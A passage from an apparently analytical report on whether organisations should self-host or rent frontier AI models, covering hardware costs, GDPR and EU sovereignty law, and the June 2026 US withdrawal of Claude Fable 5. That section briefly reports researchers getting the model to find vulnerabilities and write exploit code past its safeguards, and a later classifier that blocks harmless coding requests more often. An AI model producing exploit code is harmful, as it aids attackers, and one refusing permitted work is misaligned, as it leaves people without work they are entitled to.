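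Running a model close to the frontier takes far more memory. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3* (Taboga, 2026). At four bits (half a byte) per parameter, its weights take up 1.4 terabytes. DeepSeek-R1, which the Bonn hospital runs on a server with eight graphics processors, has 671 billion parameters, less than a quarter as many.

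All of those weights need to be in the graphics processors' own memory for the model to run at a reasonable speed. Eight of Nvidia's H200 processors, a common choice for AI servers in 2025, have 1.13 terabytes in total (141 gigabytes each), which is too little. Eight of the newer B300 processors have about 2.3 terabytes (288 gigabytes each), so one such server can hold Kimi K3 at four bits with about 0.9 terabytes to spare.

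Four bits can represent only 16 values, so storing a parameter this way means rounding it, which can make the model's answers worse. The download page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, which also has 2.8 trillion parameters, lists it as 8-bit. At eight bits per parameter, the weights would take up 2.8 terabytes, more than a single B300 server holds. An organisation that compresses the weights to fit its server should test the compressed version, because the published scores may have been measured on the larger one.

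The spare memory fills quickly. While a model answers, it stores intermediate results for every token in the conversation, so memory use grows with the length of each conversation and the number of simultaneous users. K3.1 Pro accepts about a million tokens at a time. A server that can handle a hundred short chats may handle only a few agents that are each reading a large collection of documents.

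Kimi K3.1 Pro activates 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). This reduces the computing per token but not the memory needed, because the next token may use different parameters. At four bits per parameter, the processors still have to read about 52 gigabytes of weights to produce one token. A busy host spreads that reading over many customers' requests by processing them together. A hospital with three people online at night has too few requests to do this, but it pays for the same machine.

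According to Taboga, even Moonshot could not meet demand for Kimi K3 after the July launch, and it stopped taking new subscriptions for a time. The model was also the slowest of the six he compared, at 33 tokens a second against 73 for Claude Fable 5. An organisation that needs the service all day would want a second server in case the first fails, which doubles the hardware.

### When self-hosting pays for itself

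Self-hosting replaces the supplier's price per token with a large fixed cost every year and a small marginal cost, mainly electricity, for each extra token. The two arrangements cost the same when

Tokens per year = fixed cost ÷ (hosted price − marginal cost)

Suppose the fixed cost is $1.2 million a year, the hosted price is $3 per million tokens and the marginal cost is $0.60. Each million tokens saves $2.40, so the organisation breaks even at 500 billion tokens a year. A 3,000-word discharge letter and its summary take about 4,400 tokens, so a hospital would need to process 114 million letters a year to break even, far more than any hospital writes. A company with 1,000 programmers would need each of them to use 2 million tokens per working day, which is conceivable if their agents reread large amounts of code all day.

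The $3 figure matches the average price at Moonshot's rates for K3.1 Pro when a customer sends seven input tokens for every output token. Three months earlier, Kimi K3 cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, or $4.50 on average for the same mix, and the break-even volume was 308 billion tokens. An organisation that bought hardware in July based on that figure would have seen it rise to 500 billion by late October. Discounts raise the break-even volume further. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* lists a 90% discount for input that the host has recently processed, which agents often send again. If half the input qualifies, the average price falls to $2.21 and the break-even volume rises to about 744 billion.

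Self-hosting costs more per token when hardware sits idle, because the fixed cost is spread over fewer tokens. Suppose the system could process a trillion tokens a year running continuously.

| Share of capacity used | Tokens per year | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000bn | $1.80 |
| 50% | 500bn | $3.00 |
| 30% | 300bn | $4.60 |
| 10% | 100bn | $12.60 |

An office that works 50 hours a week uses its server at most 30% of the time, even if staff keep it fully busy during those hours. It would pay $4.60 for what a host sells at $3, unless it can find work for the server overnight, such as coding old records. Uneven demand also raises the break-even volume. If a rush every morning forces the organisation to buy 50% more capacity, the fixed cost rises to $1.8 million and the break-even volume to 750 billion tokens, although the yearly workload is the same.

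The fixed cost so far covers only the machines and the space they occupy. The next table goes back to the original $1.2 million and adds invented but modest figures for everything else.

| Cost added | Fixed cost per year | Break-even tokens per year |
|---|---|---|
| Machines and space | $1.20m | 500bn |
| Three engineers, $0.60m | $1.80m | 750bn |
| Evaluating models, $0.12m | $1.92m | 800bn |
| Security and audits, $0.24m | $2.16m | 900bn |
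| Upgrades, $0.24m | $2.40m | 1,000bn |

Customers of hosted models have to evaluate them and secure their own systems too, so only the extra work belongs in the table. Upgrades are the easiest item to leave out, but without them the organisation falls further behind every day. With all costs included, the organisation would break even only by running the system at full capacity all year, which no real organisation does.

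The result looks better if the organisation would otherwise rent the best model. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, or $12 on average for the same mix, which lowers the break-even volume to about 211 billion tokens. But Fable 5.2 does better work, and the organisation has to subtract the value of that improvement from its savings. It should also count tokens per finished task, since models differ widely in how much they write before answering. In Taboga's figures, Kimi K3 cost 70% less per output token than Claude Fable 5 but only 57% less to run through the same set of tests.

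An organisation that self-hosts below the break-even volume pays extra for control. At 250 billion tokens a year, self-hosting costs $2.55 million with all the costs in the table included, which is $1.8 million more than the $0.75 million it costs to rent the same model from a host. If self-hosting lowers the yearly chance of a serious leak by 1.5 percentage points, as in the earlier example, a leak would have to cost more than $120 million for the lower risk alone to justify the extra cost.

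## How data protection and sovereignty law narrows the choice

Sometimes the law determines the choice of model before an organisation calculates a break-even point. More often it leaves several options open but attaches conditions that raise running costs or change the expected losses from leaks and interruptions. In Europe, data protection law governs what organisations may do with personal data. A newer set of sovereignty rules, much of it still in draft, addresses which governments can access an organisation's data or cut off its service.

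### When a prompt becomes a transfer

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, covers any information about an identified or identifiable person. A hospital discharge letter without the patient's name can still fall under it, because an age, an admission date and a rare diagnosis may be enough to identify the patient.

A hospital that sends such letters to a hosted model is the controller, the party that decides what the data is for. The host is normally its processor, which handles the data on the hospital's instructions. The hospital needs a legal basis for using the data, a further justification for using health data, adequate security, and a contract that binds the host. If the hospital hosts the model itself, it still needs all of these except the contract.

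The GDPR sets extra rules for transfers of personal data outside the European Economic Area, which is the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. It does not define a transfer, so the European Data Protection Board, the joint body of the EU's privacy regulators, set out a test in guidelines it finalised in 2023. Under this test, a transfer takes place when an organisation subject to the GDPR sends personal data to a separate organisation outside the area, or gives that organisation access to it.

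A German hospital that sends letters to a model on the developer's servers in Ohio is making an international data transfer, even under zero data retention, when the servers delete the text almost immediately. Remote access also counts as a transfer, for example when an outside contractor in India opens a file stored in Frankfurt. A hospital doctor who reads the same file on a trip abroad does not make a transfer, because she is not a separate organisation from the hospital.

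### Schrems II and the EU–US framework

Every transfer of personal data out of the EU needs a legal ground. The simplest is an adequacy decision, in which the European Commission finds that a country protects personal data about as well as the EU does. Without one, most organisations use standard contractual clauses, which are Commission-approved terms that commit the recipient to protecting the data.

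In July 2020, the EU's Court of Justice annulled Privacy Shield, the adequacy decision for the United States, in a case that began with a complaint by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems. In the judgment, known as Schrems II, the Court found that American surveillance law allowed more collection than was strictly necessary and gave Europeans no effective remedy in court. The Court left the standard contractual clauses in place but noted that a contract cannot bind a foreign government. An organisation that relies on the clauses must therefore check whether the recipient country's law and practice give protection essentially equivalent to the EU's. If they don't, it has to add safeguards to make up the difference or stop the transfer.

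Encryption can protect a backup whose key never leaves Europe, but it does little for an ordinary hosted model, which needs readable text to produce an answer. The Board considered cloud services of this kind in its 2021 recommendations and could not think of a technical measure that would be enough where the foreign authorities' powers are excessive.

The Commission adopted a new adequacy decision, the EU–US Data Privacy Framework, in July 2023, after the United States had put new limits on surveillance and set up a body to hear Europeans' complaints. It covers only American companies that certify that they follow its rules, so a buyer has to check that the supplier is on the list of certified companies. A transfer to a listed company needs no separate assessment of American law. The French politician Philippe Latombe asked the EU's General Court to annul the framework. The court refused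 in September 2025, judging the framework on the situation in 2023, and he appealed to the Court of Justice. The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), a draft law published in June, still counts the framework among the EU's existing rules.

A buyer can rely on the EU-US Data Privacy Framework while it stands, but the Court of Justice annulled both of its predecessors, Safe Harbour in 2015 and Privacy Shield in 2020. The second annulment took effect without a grace period. Legal risk therefore accounts for part of the expected loss from interruption, and a sensible contract includes the standard contractual clauses as a fallback.

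### Why residency does not give sovereignty

Data residency means that data stays in a given territory, while data sovereignty means that only the chosen jurisdiction's law and authorities can reach it. The difference mattered in practice in 2013, when American investigators served Microsoft with a warrant for emails stored in Dublin. Microsoft refused to hand them over, and the case had reached the Supreme Court when Congress settled the question with the CLOUD Act in 2018.

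Under that Act, a communications or cloud provider subject to American jurisdiction must produce data in its "possession, custody, or control", whether the data is inside or outside the United States. An investigator obtains a warrant from a judge and serves it on the American company, which must then retrieve the data. Storing the data in Frankfurt does not prevent this if the parent company can access the servers there.

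By contrast, Article 48 of the GDPR does not recognise a foreign court's order as a sufficient reason to hand over personal data unless the order rests on an international agreement, such as a treaty on legal assistance. Another ground for the transfer may still apply. A provider can therefore receive an American order to disclose data that the GDPR requires it to withhold.

Under the European Data Protection Board's guidelines, sending data to an American company's European subsidiary is not a transfer if the subsidiary processes everything in Europe and gives nobody outside any access. But the customer may only use processors that offer sufficient guarantees, so it has to consider whether the subsidiary might receive a foreign order. If the subsidiary complied with one, that would be a transfer.

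For a German hospital, the main options compare as follows.

| Arrangement | Data stays in the EU | GDPR transfer | American order can reach the data through the host |
|---|---|---|---|
| American maker's servers in the United States | No | Yes | Yes |
| American cloud company's Frankfurt data centre, with no access from outside | Yes | No | Yes, if the parent can obtain the data |
| European host without American business, running an open-weight model | Yes | No | Not directly |
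| The hospital's own server | Yes | No | Not directly |

The host's nationality is only a rough guide to which country's laws apply, since a European company with large operations in the United States may also come under American jurisdiction. The model's nationality is an even weaker guide, since a Chinese open-weight model running on a hospital's own isolated server sends nothing to China.

How much a buyer should worry about American authorities obtaining its data depends on which of them might want it. A CLOUD Act warrant must relate to a particular criminal investigation, so the police cannot use one to browse a hospital's files. American foreign intelligence law gives broader powers, which were at issue in Schrems II. These laws should concern a defence ministry much more than an ordinary clinic, which has little to fear from either.

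### The Cloud and AI Development Act

On 3 June 2026, the European Commission proposed sovereignty rules for public purchasing. The draft Cloud and AI Development Act would create four "Union assurance levels" for cloud services, each building on the one below. The Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) give the criteria for each level.

| Level | Hosts under foreign control | Main conditions | Who checks |
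|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Allowed, unless their home country makes them report software flaws to its authorities before anyone is known to have exploited them | Host established in the EU; equipment and customer data in the EU unless the public body asks otherwise | The host itself |
| 2 | Allowed, if they can show that they prevent foreign access, disruption and enforcement of foreign sanctions | Staff and technical support also in the EU | An independent auditor |
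| 3 | Excluded, unless the Commission has approved the home country | Staff are EU citizens | An independent auditor |
| 4 | Excluded | No foreign control over the software either; the highest security certificate | An independent auditor |

The condition about software flaws would probably exclude Chinese-controlled hosts from every level, because since 2021 China has required companies to report such flaws to a ministry within two days. The annexes allow other foreign-controlled hosts at levels 1 and 2, which contradicts the claim in Tech Times' *EU Tech Sovereignty Laws Target Amazon, Microsoft, Google Cloud* (2026) that no American provider could legally meet the framework's standards. At level 2, approval would depend on how strictly auditors interpret the duty to prevent foreign access. An ordinary regional data centre should fail if its American parent can retrieve the data, but a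 supplier's specially separated "sovereign" cloud might pass.

National governments and EU institutions would have to carry out the risk assessments within a year of the Act taking effect, then every two years. They would identify public activities that help preserve public order, in sectors such as energy, health and transport as well as in defence and policing, and assign each to level 2, 3 or 4. They would have to consider how sensitive the data is and how much harm foreign access or an interruption could do. The Commission could overrule a level it found inadequate. An organisation that had to change hosts would have at most 12 months to do so.

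All other public bodies would need level 1. For example, a public hospital might keep patient records with a level 3 host and run its staff newsletter on a level 1 service. A public buyer could depart from the rules if no suitable recognised service existed, if a similar tender in the past year had attracted no suitable bids, or if compliance would be disproportionately expensive.

Private companies in critical sectors could make similar assessments voluntarily. The Commission could later require them to do so and to reduce the risks they find. On its blog Inside Global Tech, the law firm Covington says it expects the framework to create uncertainty until governments finish their assessments, and that public bodies may delay moving to the cloud in the meantime. The Commission expects regulated private companies to copy public buyers' requirements, so the levels could shape private purchases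 that the Act does not cover.

None of this is law yet. Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have an equal say under the ordinary legislative procedure, according to the European Parliament's *Cloud and AI Development Act* file. Euronews' *EU lawmakers push to reduce Europe's dependence on foreign cloud providers* (2026) reported on 11 November that members of Parliament want the Act to give Europe greater control over essential technologies. A week later, the European Parliament Research's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) briefing still listed the Act as legislation in progress.

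### Whether the Act reaches AI models

The assurance levels apply to cloud computing services, which EU law defines broadly as remote, on-demand access to a shared and scalable pool of computing resources. A hosted model that a ministry rents through its cloud account seems to fit this definition, so the host would need the required level. A model maker's own chat application fits less clearly. A ministry that runs an open-weight model on its own servers is not buying a cloud service, so the levels would not apply. If hosts with a high assurance level are scarce or expensive, ministries would have a reason to self-host.

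A model might also count as part of a cloud service's software. The annexes cover software but not hardware, and EU law defines software as computer code. Weights are numbers that code reads, so lawyers could argue either way. This matters most at level 4, where no foreign company may have effective control over how a software component develops. If a European host offered Kimi K3.1 Pro, it could keep its copy for ever and train it further, but Moonshot would still decide what the next version will be. A strict auditor might therefore reject the model, which would limit the most sensitive public work to models developed in Europe. The capability gap would then be wider than the gap between the best hosted model and the best open-weight model.

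The Act explicitly covers AI systems in its criteria for awarding contracts. Public bodies buying innovative cloud services or AI systems would have to give some credit for a bidder's contribution to European industry. The Commission suggests at most 15 points out of 120 and says these points must not decide the award. An American system that scored 20 points higher on the other criteria would still win.

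### The case for the Act and two objections

The Commission argues that Europe depends too much on too few foreign companies. European providers' share of the EU cloud market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has not recovered, while three companies from outside the EU hold more than 70%. Their home governments can demand data or order them to stop serving a customer. The Data Privacy Framework covers data transfers but not this dependence. The Commission's argument gained support when a leading American model was abruptly suspended. Mondaq's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans* notes that this happened nine days after the Commission published its proposals.

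Foreign suppliers object that the Act discriminates. Peters (2026) makes this argument in *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation*, written for the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade body for technology companies. According to the Parliament's briefing, several EU stakeholders support the proposal, and most critics are from outside the EU.

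Different treatment is easy to defend when it reflects a difference in legal exposure. A company that must obey American orders is a greater risk to a European ministry than one that does not have to, and world trade rules on public purchasing allow exceptions for public order. But to be approved at level 3, a foreign country must also keep its market open to European cloud services and give European companies equal access to its public contracts. These conditions make the objection more convincing because they do nothing to protect data.

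Warso and Irion (2026), in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, argue nearly the opposite, that the Act is more likely to preserve the status quo than to reduce dependence on foreign hosts. About 70% of public-sector activities would stay at level 1, outside the risk assessment, and level 2 would still allow American companies' "sovereign cloud" arrangements. They also fear that the levels would limit what public bodies can demand, because a body whose work does not affect public order might be unable to require more than level 1. The Commission could also approve the United States for level 3 after the Act is passed, perhaps under political pressure.

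That last step would be hard to justify under the proposed text. An approved country must have no means of forcing a provider to interrupt its service or of impeding the supply of the latest technology. The United States has the means to do both, through its sanctions and export controls. But the Commission would make the decision, and Warso and Irion want it to consult the public and publish its reasoning first.

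They also find a gap in the protection against training. From level 2 up, foreign companies may not train AI on data generated by using the service, but the criterion does not explicitly mention all the data a customer enters. The list of evidence for auditors is wider and includes contracts that cover data "processed or generated". Since that list is only indicative, a public buyer should put the wider wording in its contract.

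The two objections are compatible, because the Act would shut American companies out of the most sensitive public work but leave them most of the rest. A city council that wanted a strong hosted model for ordinary correspondence would notice little change, but a police force might lose access to one.

### Banks in Europe and companies in India

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025, focuses more on whether a service will keep working than on where its data is. The Commission's summary mentions due diligence on cloud providers, and risk management and regular testing by the providers. DORA also requires a firm to keep a register of its technology contracts. If a service supports a critical or important function, the contract must give the firm the right to audit the provider and to terminate the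 contract, and the firm must have a tested plan for leaving.

A bank may therefore use an American hosted model to assess loan applications, but it has to know what it would do if the model became unavailable. It can plan to switch hosts if the model is open-weight, but if only the maker offers the model, the bank needs a substitute that it has already tested. DORA thus makes depending on one supplier more burdensome but does not forbid it. The bank's duties are much lighter if it uses the same model to draft its staff newsletter.

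India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 allows organisations to transfer personal data abroad unless the government restricts it, whereas the GDPR permits a transfer only if the exporter has a legal ground for it. Rules issued in November 2025 also let the government require organisations it designates as "significant" to keep specified data in India. An Indian hospital can therefore use an American model without assessing American surveillance law, but the government could later remove that option by notice.

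*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) supports placing the heaviest duties on the largest users of data, because uniform duties burden small companies more. It adds that the approach depends on the Indian government using its power to designate organisations only for that purpose.

### What data law has done to firms

The best evidence on how firms respond to data protection law comes from *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024). It uses a large cloud provider's records to compare about 37,000 firms that used data centers only in Europe or only in the United States. The GDPR applied to the European firms but mostly not to the American ones. After adjusting for industry and earlier cloud use, the two groups followed similar trends before the law began to apply in May 2018, so the later difference between them is a reasonable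 estimate of its effect.

Two years after the GDPR took effect, European firms stored 26% less data and used 15% less computing than they would have on the American trend. The researchers estimated how firms combine data and computing, and concluded that the firms behaved as if data had become 22% more expensive. The increase was 28% for software firms and 15% for manufacturers, and it was smaller for larger firms.

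Total production costs rose much less, by between about 0.1% in manufacturing and 0.6% in software, because data is a small part of most firms' spending. That still comes to €18.1 billion a year across the EU firms in the industries studied. The estimate leaves out the benefits of privacy and any effect on innovation.

Other studies find costs of roughly similar size. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 2.1% fall in technology firms' profits. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), a systematic review, cites a 12% fall in page views and online sales in Adobe's web analytics data. Some of that fall may be due to visitors who declined tracking and so were not recorded. Demirer and colleagues also mention a study that found no short-term effect on connections between internet networks.

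These results are weaker evidence of where firms run their software. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025), a legal overview, argues that the GDPR encourages firms to bring their use of data in-house. If firms had moved files from the cloud to their own servers, the cloud provider's records would show a fall even if the firms held as much data as before. Demirer and colleagues could not see firms' own servers, but they found similar results for start-ups, which tend to have no computers outside the cloud. Firms therefore seem to have kept less data, and there is little sign of a large move to self-hosting. A firm can also bring its use of data in-house by no longer sharing it with outside partners, while still renting servers.

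The study's main sample ends in March 2020, four months before Schrems II and well before companies began sending documents to language models. It also excludes multinationals, which have the most data transfers to manage. The study is good evidence that data law changes what firms do, but it doesn't measure how many organisations have chosen a weaker model because of such law.

### What the law requires and what legal departments assume

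The firms may have responded partly out of caution. Demirer and colleagues note that the GDPR requires "appropriate" measures without specifying them, so each firm has to decide which to take. The fines encourage firms to be cautious. They can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher, and the largest so far, €1.2 billion for Meta in May 2023, was for data transfers to the United States. Yet a quarter of the 1,730 published fines the researchers collected were below €2,000.

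| Common assumption | Legal position |
|---|---|
| Personal data may never leave the EU | It may, under the Data Privacy Framework, for example, or under standard clauses backed by an assessment |
| Using an American company's European data centre is illegal | It is generally legal if the host offers sufficient guarantees |
| A European data centre keeps out American law | It does not, if an American company controls the data |
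| Zero data retention takes a service outside the GDPR | The GDPR covers any processing, however brief |
| Self-hosting is compliance enough | The organisation still needs a legal basis and adequate security |
| The Cloud and AI Development Act limits what companies may buy | It is a draft, and its purchasing rules are for public bodies |

The first two assumptions lead companies to give up capability they could legally use. In the earlier example where a leak would cost $30 million, the hosted model was worth $0.60 million a year more than the contained one, so a company that wrongly believed the law forbade the hosted model would lose that amount every year. The next three assumptions create legal risk because they lead people to think that using a particular product or server fulfils duties they still have to meet themselves.

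Medical secrecy, national health law or a customer's contract may forbid a hosted model that the GDPR would allow, and regulation did rule out hosted models at the Lausanne hospital. A manager who hears that a hosted model is "not compliant" should ask which rule forbids it. If the lawyers can name one, the organisation cannot use the model. If they mean that the model carries some risk of an order, a fine or an annulled framework, the manager should estimate the probability and cost of that risk and weigh it like any other.

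## Losing access to a hosted model

An organisation that complies with every data law can still lose access to a hosted model overnight, because the supplier or the supplier's government can withdraw it. In June 2026, everyone using Anthropic's two newest models lost access this way.

### The June 2026 withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for general use and came with strict classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests resembling preparation for a cyberattack. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of organisations for defensive security work.

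On Friday 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two models, including Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m., took effect immediately and covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours. A clinic in Ohio with only American staff would have lost Fable 5 too.

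The government did not publish its legal basis. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) thinks it most likely relied on export control rules that let officials impose a licence requirement by letter, without consultation or notice. The United States had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Rozenshtein adds that it is far from clear whether using a model remotely counts as an export. The rules had not traditionally covered online software, and in January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend them to remote access.

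The order followed a report in which researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. According to David Sacks, an adviser to the president, the White House asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Amodei declined (Wheatley, 2026, *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models*). Anthropic considered the flaw minor. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested could write the same demonstration, including Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.7. If that is right, the order kept very little from attackers, and customers could not have predicted the order from the model's capabilities.

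Customers kept access to all of Anthropic's other models. GitHub (2026) removed Fable 5 from Copilot, its coding assistant, but continued to offer Claude Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5. At GitLab, another platform for programmers, people who had selected Fable 5 got error messages until engineers removed it from the menu. GitLab's incident record, *Duo* (2026), lists manually choosing another model as the workaround. Customers had no return date to plan around. Vercel, whose gateway passes customers' requests to many models, wrote in *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway* that it did not know if or when access would resume.

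Some American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 first. The government approved this on 26 June, and Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts their number at over 100 companies and federal agencies. On 30 June the government lifted the controls, and Fable 5 returned the next day on Anthropic's own services. Anthropic had not yet given a date for customers who rented it through AWS, Google Cloud or Microsoft, but promised to restore their access as quickly as possible.

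Fable 5 returned with a new Anthropic classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless coding and debugging requests more often. Zheng (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 access restored on AI Gateway*, therefore advised Vercel's customers to name fallback models for requests that Fable 5 refused. Anthropic also changed the terms for subscribers, who could use up to half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5 until 7 July and had to buy credits after that.

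### Whether customers lost trust

Fable 5 had spread quickly before the order. In its first four days on Vercel's gateway, customers sent it 22 requests for every 100 they sent to Opus 4.8, according to Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026). After Fable 5 returned, its daily volume went back almost exactly to its earlier level. But Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) reports that nine in ten of the teams that used Fable 5 in July had never used it before.

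The figure does not show whether the early customers felt betrayed and left, because it describes July's teams, not the share of June's teams that came back. If exactly nine in ten of July's teams were new, the other tenth were returning. The share of June's teams they represent depends heavily on the number of teams, which Vercel does not publish.

| July teams for each June team | Share of June teams that returned |
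|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 3 | 30% |
| 5 | 50% |
| 10 | 100% |

July probably had many more teams using the model than June, because the model was on sale for the whole month instead of four days. Some customers had little chance to try it in June because GitHub was introducing it gradually and company administrators had to switch it on. Equal daily volume doesn't rule out a large increase in teams, since a team that tries the model twice in July counts towards the month's total but adds little to the daily average.

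Even a low return rate could have causes other than a loss of trust. People who try a model in its first week are often comparing new models and may move on anyway. Price may have mattered too. Willison thought July billing data from companies that use Ramp's payment cards supported the idea that Fable's cost had made it less popular. To separate these causes from a loss of trust, Vercel would have to compare how many of Fable 5's first users were still using it a month later with the same figure for a similarly expensive model that stayed on sale.

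The newcomers are better evidence about trust, and they suggest the opposite. They chose Fable 5 just after a widely reported withdrawal, and it quickly grew to 13.2% of spending on the gateway. Few of them can have been certain it would stay available. More likely, they thought a better model was worth using while it was available, particularly since changing models on the gateway takes one line of code.

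That convenience also limits what the data can show. An insurer with two years of tests and instructions tuned to one model has far more to lose than a gateway customer, and no insurer had built up that much around Fable 5 in its three days on sale. Withdrawing Opus 4.8, which more organisations depended on, would have been a much harder test of trust.

Foreign buyers may have reacted differently. An industry source quoted in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) expected global customers to find it harder to commit to American AI. Hürriyet Daily News' *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge* cites figures from OpenRouter, another service that passes requests to different models. The combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI there fell from 55% to 33% between January and June. The order came on 12 June, so it can't explain most of a decline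 that began in January. Cheaper open-weight models were already taking business from all three.

### What an interruption costs

The expected loss from interruption, D in the formula for comparing models, depends more on having a substitute than on the length of the outage. In the earlier invented example, the hosted model's work is worth $9 million a year and the contained model's $8 million. Nineteen days without any model would cost the organisation about $470,000. If it could use the contained model during those 19 days, it would lose only the difference in value between the two models' work, about $52,000.

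Choosing the contained model permanently costs $1 million a year in lost quality. Outages would cost an organisation with no substitute that much only if it lost its hosted model for about 41 days every year. For ordinary office work, the risk of interruption is therefore a good reason to have a tested substitute, but not to give up the stronger model. The calculation changes where a stoppage does harm beyond the lost output, for example if an ambulance service uses the model to sort emergency calls.

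A substitute only helps if it survives the event that removed the first model.

| Event | Another model from the same maker | A model from another American maker | A downloaded open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model is withdrawn | Available | Available | Available |
| A government bars the maker's products | Unavailable | Available | Available |
| Washington restricts all the strongest American models | Older models may remain | Older models may remain | Available |

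The scenario in the last row is plausible. OpenAI limited its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners at the US government's request (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). A European company that had planned to replace Fable 5 with GPT-5.6 would have found that model unavailable too.

Restricting a model before launch does less damage to customers, because nobody has built anything on it yet. Anthropic has promised to give the government earlier access for testing, which could lead to delayed launches instead of sudden withdrawals. It also wants Congress to create a transparent legal process for blocking unsafe models. This would make the risk of losing access easier to estimate, though it wouldn't guarantee access.

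The same substitutes also help during ordinary faults, which are more frequent. On 16 July, Copilot users had trouble with Fable 5 for four and a half hours because of a problem at an outside provider. At the peak, about 31% of requests failed. According to GitHub's *Claude Fable 5 experiencing degraded performance* (2026), users could avoid the errors by selecting another model.

### Retired versions, higher prices and regional bans

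Customers lose models much more often through retirement than through government orders. Old models occupy processors that suppliers could use for newer ones, so suppliers eventually switch them off. They usually give notice, and Anthropic promises at least 60 days for publicly released models. In April 2025, less than two months after launching GPT-4.5 Preview, OpenAI gave three months' notice that it would remove the model from its API. Consumers may get less warning. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT the same day, then restored it for paying users after complaints.

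Most customers hardly notice retirements because they have already moved on. On Vercel's gateway, 81% of the tokens in July 2026 went to models that had not been available there six months earlier. Retirements are harder on an organisation that must prove its tool still works as tested. If a hospital checks 1,000 past letters with each new version and a specialist spends five minutes on each letter, the check takes about 83 hours. Sixty days is enough for that if the new version passes. If it fails, the hospital has to rewrite its instructions and test again before the old model disappears.

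A hosted model's behaviour can also change while the model remains available. Fable 5 had the same weights in July as in June, but the new classifier made it refuse more coding requests. A customer who had recorded only the model's name would have had no explanation for the extra refusals.

A price increase can make a hosted model too expensive for a particular task, which ends access for that task even though the model is still on sale. In the invented example, with a leak cost of $30 million, the hosted model was worth $0.60 million a year more than the contained one. If its annual running costs rose by more than that, the organisation would do better to switch. The average price per token for the leading closed models on Vercel's gateway rose by about 12% in June, though part of the rise may have come from customers choosing more expensive models rather than suppliers raising their prices.

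Regional bans can come from the supplier or from the customer's own government. OpenAI blocked access to its API from China in July 2024. In September 2025, Anthropic excluded companies more than 50% owned by Chinese entities, wherever they operate. A Chinese group's Singapore subsidiary could therefore lose access without changing anything it does. In Italy, the data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data in March 2023, and OpenAI took ChatGPT offline there for about four weeks.

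### The dispute over military uses

Suppliers also restrict how customers may use a model. The most serious conflict over such limits began as a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War.

The department had used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, since March 2025, and that July it gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the department demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two bans. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing law did not account for the surveillance that AI makes possible.

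On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) records that he threatened either to label the company a supply chain risk or to invoke the Defense Production Act, which could compel it to provide the service without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even on work unrelated to the military. A contractor with no part in the dispute would therefore have had to stop using Claude, even to write its marketing.

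Two courts have since reached different results under different laws. On 27 August, the California court ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. It found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had misused the law on supply chain risks. The court accepted that the department may choose any supplier it likes. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government would probably appeal.

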